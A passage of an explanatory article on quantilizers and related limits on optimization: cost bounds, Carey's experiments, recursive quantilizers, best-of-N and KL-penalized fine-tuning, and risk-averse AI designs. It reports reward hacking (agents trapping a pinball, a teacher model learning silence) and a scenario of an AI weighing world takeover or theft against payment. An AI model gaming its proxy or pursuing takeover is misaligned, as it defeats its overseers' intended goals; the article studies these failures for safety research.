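If the proxy score has nothing to do with these distant effects, the top slice should keep about as much of the good as of the bad. But designers cannot assume that, especially if the system is intelligent enough to predict the effects. Carey made the worry exact by asking which agent has the best guaranteed result when hidden effects can be positive or negative. The designers know that the human's average hidden effect is no worse than −k, and an adversary chooses everything else. The answer depends on how large the effects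 can be:

- **Benefits have a limit, and harms may not.** A quantilizer with a suitable q has the best guarantee. This includes Taylor's original case, in which the limit on benefits is zero.
- **Harms have a limit, and benefits may not.** Either maximizing or exact imitation has the best guarantee.
- **Neither has a limit.** Only exact imitation has any guarantee.

The four trading plans from the previous section illustrate the case of limited harm. The table shows guaranteed true profits, in millions of dollars, with k = 1 when each plan can do at most $3 million of hidden harm and when each can do at most $8 million.

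| Agent | Harm of at most 3 | Harm of at most 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2.75 | **2.75** |
| q = 0.4 | 3.38 | −1.63 |
| q = 0.15 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| Maximizer | **7.00** | 2.00 |

The adversary can assign the maximum harm to every plan in a quantilizer's slice, then offset that harm in the human's average by giving a large hidden benefit to plan D, which the quantilizer never picks. A maximizer faces the same maximum harm, so the agent may as well choose the plan with the highest score.

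When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, the same trick removes the guarantee for any agent that departs from the human at all, even a 0.99-quantilizer. Such an agent takes some action more often than the human does and another less often. The adversary makes the first harmful and the second beneficial, in proportions that keep the human's average at zero, and can then increase both without limit.

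For a narrow task, such as choosing among routine trades, it may be reasonable to assume that the human's actions have no great hidden benefits. For a general system that acts on its own over many years, it seems more realistic to assume no limit on those benefits. In that case, under the theory, the system should simply imitate humans, which gives up the improvement over them that quantilizers were meant to provide. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and a quantilizer without a guarantee may still do well in practice.

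### First experiments

Carey also ran some of the first tests with human demonstrations, using three simple control tasks and video games. Each quantilizer was a small neural network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

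| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True goal | What the maximizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

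Both imitation and the quantilizers, with q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, got better true results than the maximizers in all three tasks. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

Hopper illustrates the basic idea well. Human demonstrations with more forward lean also tended to show better movement, so selecting the top 1% on this proxy gave the network better examples to copy. The maximizer pushed the proxy beyond the human range and fell over.

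The theory had predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks in which hidden effects could not be positive. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the gap. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data to train a network on. Carey noted that the theorems assume access to γ itself, whereas the experiments had only a sample from it and a network that imitated the selected sample imperfectly.

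### Recursive quantilizers

If people cannot write down a good γ or a good utility function, perhaps a system could improve both. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. His design quantilizes over question-answering systems, each of which can answer ordinary questions and also propose a safe distribution over such systems and a way to score them.

People supply the first distribution and scoring rule, and a quantilizer draws from the highest-scoring part of that distribution. In the next round, one of the resulting systems supplies a new scoring rule, another supplies a new safe distribution, and the quantilization is repeated. The process continues until another round makes no difference. Direct human feedback always shapes the first round, but later rounds can interpret it less literally, for example by treating some of it as a person's mistake.

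Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this. One reason is that every round adds risk. If the cost bound allows a 1% chance of catastrophe in each round, it guarantees nothing after a hundred rounds. The total risk could stay small if each round made the next one much safer. For example, risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. Demski thought there might be an argument that this would happen, but did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

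Random choice is also more dangerous in this setting. A poor scoring rule in one round selects a poor system, which then supplies the scoring rule or the distribution for a later round, and the process may not correct the error. The first distribution has to be good enough that each round tends to improve on the last.

Demski's third reason returns to the comparison between c and s. Systems that fit the human data well and share human values are rare, so finding one requires a very small q. Demski argued that for each such system there are probably many others that are just as coherent but have different values, and that choosing one of those would be a catastrophe. In that case c is larger than q, and the bound c/q is greater than 1.

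One proposed fix was to start from a system that is already capable and well-behaved, and let γ cover only small changes to it. Catastrophic changes would then need to be rare only among those small changes. But this requires a measure of distance under which small changes are safe, and a system that differs from the original in a single answer might still choose a successor with the opposite values. The fix also requires that someone has already built a capable and well-behaved system.

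## Language models as the base distribution, 2022–2026

A language model that has only learned to predict human text is the first practical candidate for γ. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output y gives γ(y), the probability of the whole output. Engineers don't have to write down what people tend to do, and they can draw far more samples from the model than a human demonstrator could supply.

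Taylor had no such model in 2015. A reader of her post on the cost bound commented that there seemed to be no tractable algorithm for sampling from the distribution she described. Training an agent to do this also looked hard, because nobody can observe the hidden costs that training would have to penalize. But if q is not too small, an agent can draw about 1/q samples and score them.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn describes sampling from a suitably prompted model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The prompt matters because human text includes plenty of fraud and malice. A prompt could ask how a good person would do the task, but the model might then imitate someone who merely thinks he is good. Jermyn also doubted that quantilizing adds much, since whatever makes the system more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. This is true in the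 worst case that the cost bound allows. But if harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the highest-scoring outputs are no more harmful than the rest, so quantilizing improves performance without reducing safety.

### Best-of-N sampling

Developers already use a method close to quantilizing, called best-of-N sampling. They draw N outputs from a language model, score each with a reward model (usually a second model trained on human judgments), and return the highest-scoring one. Like the maximizer limited to 100 samples of human behavior, best-of-N satisfies the cost bound, with 1/q = N, however bad the reward model is.

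Taylor's optimality proof implies that best-of-n sampling can do no better than a quantilizer with the same bound, and it does somewhat worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, best-of-10 takes the harmful action in just under 1% of runs, about as often as the 0.1-quantilizer. But its average score is 909.6 instead of 950.5, because about a third of the time none of its ten samples is in the top 10%. Drawing 1,000 samples and picking at random among the best 100 raises the average score to about 950, and no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under γ.

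All this sampling takes a lot of compute. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* proposes fine-tuning a model to mimic the best-of-N distribution, so that one sample is enough. The training brings the model close to that distribution only on average, so some outputs may still exceed the cap.

The cap applies to a single selection and multiplies over repeated selections, as it does for a quantilizer. If the starting model has already been trained with reinforcement learning, the bound limits how far the agent departs from that model, which may itself behave very differently from a human.

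### A limit on the average

Fine-tuning usually limits departure from the starting model in a different way. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give the objective that most of these methods share:

average reward − β × KL(π‖γ), where KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/γ(y))

Here π is the fine-tuned model, γ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the outputs that π produces. A huge increase in the probability of one output therefore adds little to the penalty if π still rarely produces that output.

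Suppose the base distribution γ gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, and the policy π raises it to 10% and scales everything else down in proportion. The KL divergence of π from γ is 0.1 × ln(100,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9), or about 1.06 nats. A q-quantilizer whose slice contains only whole actions has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), which equals 1.06 nats when q is about 0.35. That quantilizer can make the catastrophe at most about 2.9 times as likely as it is under γ, or 2.9 in a million.

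Under a KL limit, making the catastrophe rarer in γ barely helps. If its probability is one in a trillion, a limit of 1.06 nats still allows π to raise it to about 4.5%, while the quantilizer's bound falls a millionfold. Developers who hope a good base model will keep disasters rare therefore get much less protection from a KL limit than from a cap on how much each output's probability can increase.

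A model that fully optimizes the penalized objective does have a cap, provided that the reward is bounded. The best π has the form

π(y) = γ(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. The factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With β at about 0.086, a model that earns 1 for the one-in-a-million catastrophe and 0 for everything else will cause it 10% of the time.

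How far the optimum departs from the starting model depends on the shape of the reward as well as the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues replace the raw reward with a percentile, the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. This keeps high rewards from being very rare, since 10% of the starting model's outputs are always in the top tenth. Their formula for Z implies that the optimum multiplies the probability of any output by at most about 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. At that setting, the exact optimum obeys essentially the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, although actual training only approximates it.

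| Method | Largest factor | Average percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 95.0 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 1.40 |
| KL penalty on percentile reward, β = 0.1 | 10 | 90.0 | 1.30 |

The quantilizer gets the highest score for a given cap. At a given KL divergence, best-of-N scores higher than the quantilizer, which would average only the 86th percentile at 1.30 nats. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that best-of-N is essentially what KL-penalized training produces after a particular transformation of the reward, and that its win rate against the base model is essentially the best possible for its KL divergence. The best method therefore depends on whether the designers fear many modest departures from γ or a few enormous ones.

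PPO and GRPO, the two reinforcement learning methods that Matrenok and colleagues discuss, both include a KL term in their standard forms. But developers choose β, and at β = 0 the objective no longer ties the model to γ. Human text then matters only as the starting point for training.

### When the imitator is unsure

A language model only estimates how people behave, and its estimates are least reliable in new situations. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make a KL limit nearly useless, even with an ideal imitator.

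Their imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the human's past actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that imitates the human well, there is another that behaves identically until some event first occurs, then pursues the proxy utility almost perfectly. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no evidence before then favors the first program. If the switch makes the second program Δ bits longer, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 1/2^Δ to behavior that the human might never show.

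Δ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the utility function and the target score, plus a small constant. An agent with a KL budget of Δ bits can therefore wait for a simple new event and then pursue its proxy utility almost without restraint. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets but keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

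The paper mentions quantilizers only as a related approach, but its proof seems to apply to them too. The proof shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 1/2^Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The near-optimal policy's sequences score very highly, so they rank at the top for the quantilizer. If q is 1/2^Δ or less, the top q fraction consists entirely of plans that score about as well as the near-optimal policy or better. The cost bound still holds relative to the imitator, but the imitator may pose a risk of catastrophe that the human does not.

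For larger q, the quantilizer is much safer than an agent with a KL budget. Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the imitator gives near-optimal behavior exactly the minimum probability, about one in a million. If q is about one in 1,000, or 10 bits, the quantilizer behaves that way about one time in 1,000. An agent with a KL budget of 10 bits could do so 55% of the time.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a fine-tuned agent based on the same model played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

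The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent cost almost no further KL divergence. With 20 nats, the teacher could pay for the switch early and keep to it. With 10, it spent nearly the whole budget on the switch and succeeded only partly. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared transcripts:

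| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. They therefore infer that the agent was further from human behavior than from the base model that imitates it. Conversations twice as long had at least as large a share of empty replies, so a small KL divergence per token provides little reassurance.

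The experiment supports part of the theory, since an agent found and amplified a simple, inhuman behavior that the base model had not ruled out. But it does not test the claim that near-optimal plans are simple because a short program can search for them, since silence is simple for other reasons. Some of the effect may also come from language models' tendency to continue patterns already in the text.

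Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the human, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "sell" 70%, "hold" 29% and "delete the records" 1%, and another gives 50%, 50% and 0. The imitator sells with probability 50%, holds with probability 29%, asks for help with probability 21%, and never deletes the records. If the set contains the true model, which is very likely with a cautious enough setting, the imitator is no more likely than the human to take any given action. A quantilizer over this imitator would satisfy the cost bound relative to the actual human, if asking for help does no harm.

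The chance of asking falls toward zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator, even approximately, at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since every model in the ensemble might miss the same possibility. They also expect any such limit to reduce performance, and aim for a "decently-superhuman" system.

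### Choosing how hard to optimize

Even with a good γ, designers still have to choose q. Taylor's guarantee for a proxy with average error k was the expected proxy utility minus k/q, but she did not explain how to find k. In January 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed estimating the proxy's reliability from labeled examples not used to train it. Standard learning theory then gives an upper limit on the average error in ordinary cases. The agent picks the distribution over plans with the best guaranteed result, so it optimizes harder as the proxy gets more reliable. In Gillen's toy example with 40 possible plans, the best q ranged from 0.63 down to 0.02.

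With Gillen's measure of error, the best distribution is not always a quantilizer. Sometimes it also drops the highest-scoring plans, because the estimates for them are too uncertain.

The amount of testing needed is a serious limitation. If errors run from 0 to 1 and the proxy makes none in 10,000 test cases, the designers can be 95% confident that k is below about 0.0003. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.3 at q = 0.001 and up to 3 at q = 0.0001, which is more than the maximum error of 1. Gillen also acknowledged that the bound provides little information about situations that never occur in the training data, and that people can label only outcomes they can evaluate. He expected the lost performance to tempt developers to bypass the limit.

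Studies of best-of-N show that too much selection does harm in practice. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to pick among N answers that a language model gave to grade-school math problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, although the chosen answers kept getting high scores from the reward model.

Huang and colleagues measure departure from γ by how many times more probable each output is under the system than under γ, averaged over the outputs the system produces. This average factor is at most 1/q for a q-quantilizer. It is about 10,000 for the 1.06-nat example, because a rare catastrophe that adds little to KL divergence can greatly increase the average factor. They proved that if the best comparison system has an average factor of C and the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error under γ is ε, no method can guarantee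 a shortfall below ¼ × ε × √C. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.25 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Their sampling method penalizes the average factor, and its performance does not decline as the number of samples grows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of sampling methods. It offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, for stopping near the peak. But locating the peak requires some information about the true reward, which is available for math problems with known answers but not for the hidden costs that Taylor had in mind.

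Another remedy is to fix the target before adding computation. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, cut an existing answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending. Apart from a correction for length, the method always keeps a new answer that scores better and sometimes keeps a worse one. Repeating this brings the samples closer to the KL-penalized optimum for a chosen β without moving that target further from γ. In tests on math problems, the results did not decline as computation grew. A quantilizer with a fixed q has the same advantage over best-of-N, since extra samples only locate its cutoff more precisely.

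### Quantilizers and risk-averse AI

Researchers now study limits on optimization mostly without quantilizers. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry lists only one post from after 2024. In a 2024 discussion of an alternative design, one of its developers argued that plain randomization is not enough and that an agent should choose plans by explicit safety criteria. But researchers still compare systems with a trusted starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true goal under a base policy, but doing worse on the true goal than that policy does. In its traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving.

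A more recent proposal would make AI systems cautious by shaping their preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training systems so that each additional dollar's worth of resources matters less to them than the one before. The paper's ideal is the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α at 0.01 per dollar, a system with a 50% chance of taking over the world would instead cooperate for a promised payment of about $394 if it thought it had a 51% chance of being paid.

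When a reader asked about Taylor's paper in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the authors replied that quantilizers were similar in spirit. The author noted two differences: a risk-averse system can still maximize expected utility, and how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The two designs protect against different failures. Risk aversion is meant to keep a system with the wrong goals from gambling on a rebellion, but it gives little protection if the system is nearly certain to win. It can also encourage small thefts that are likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an overly risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than take a 51% chance of $394. A quantilizer's cap applies however attractive or certain a plan looks, but only if the agent actually chooses by drawing from γ. Best-of-N meets that condition for modest values of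 N because an outside program makes the selection. Nobody has shown how to train a model that keeps to such a cap when it searches for plans on its own.
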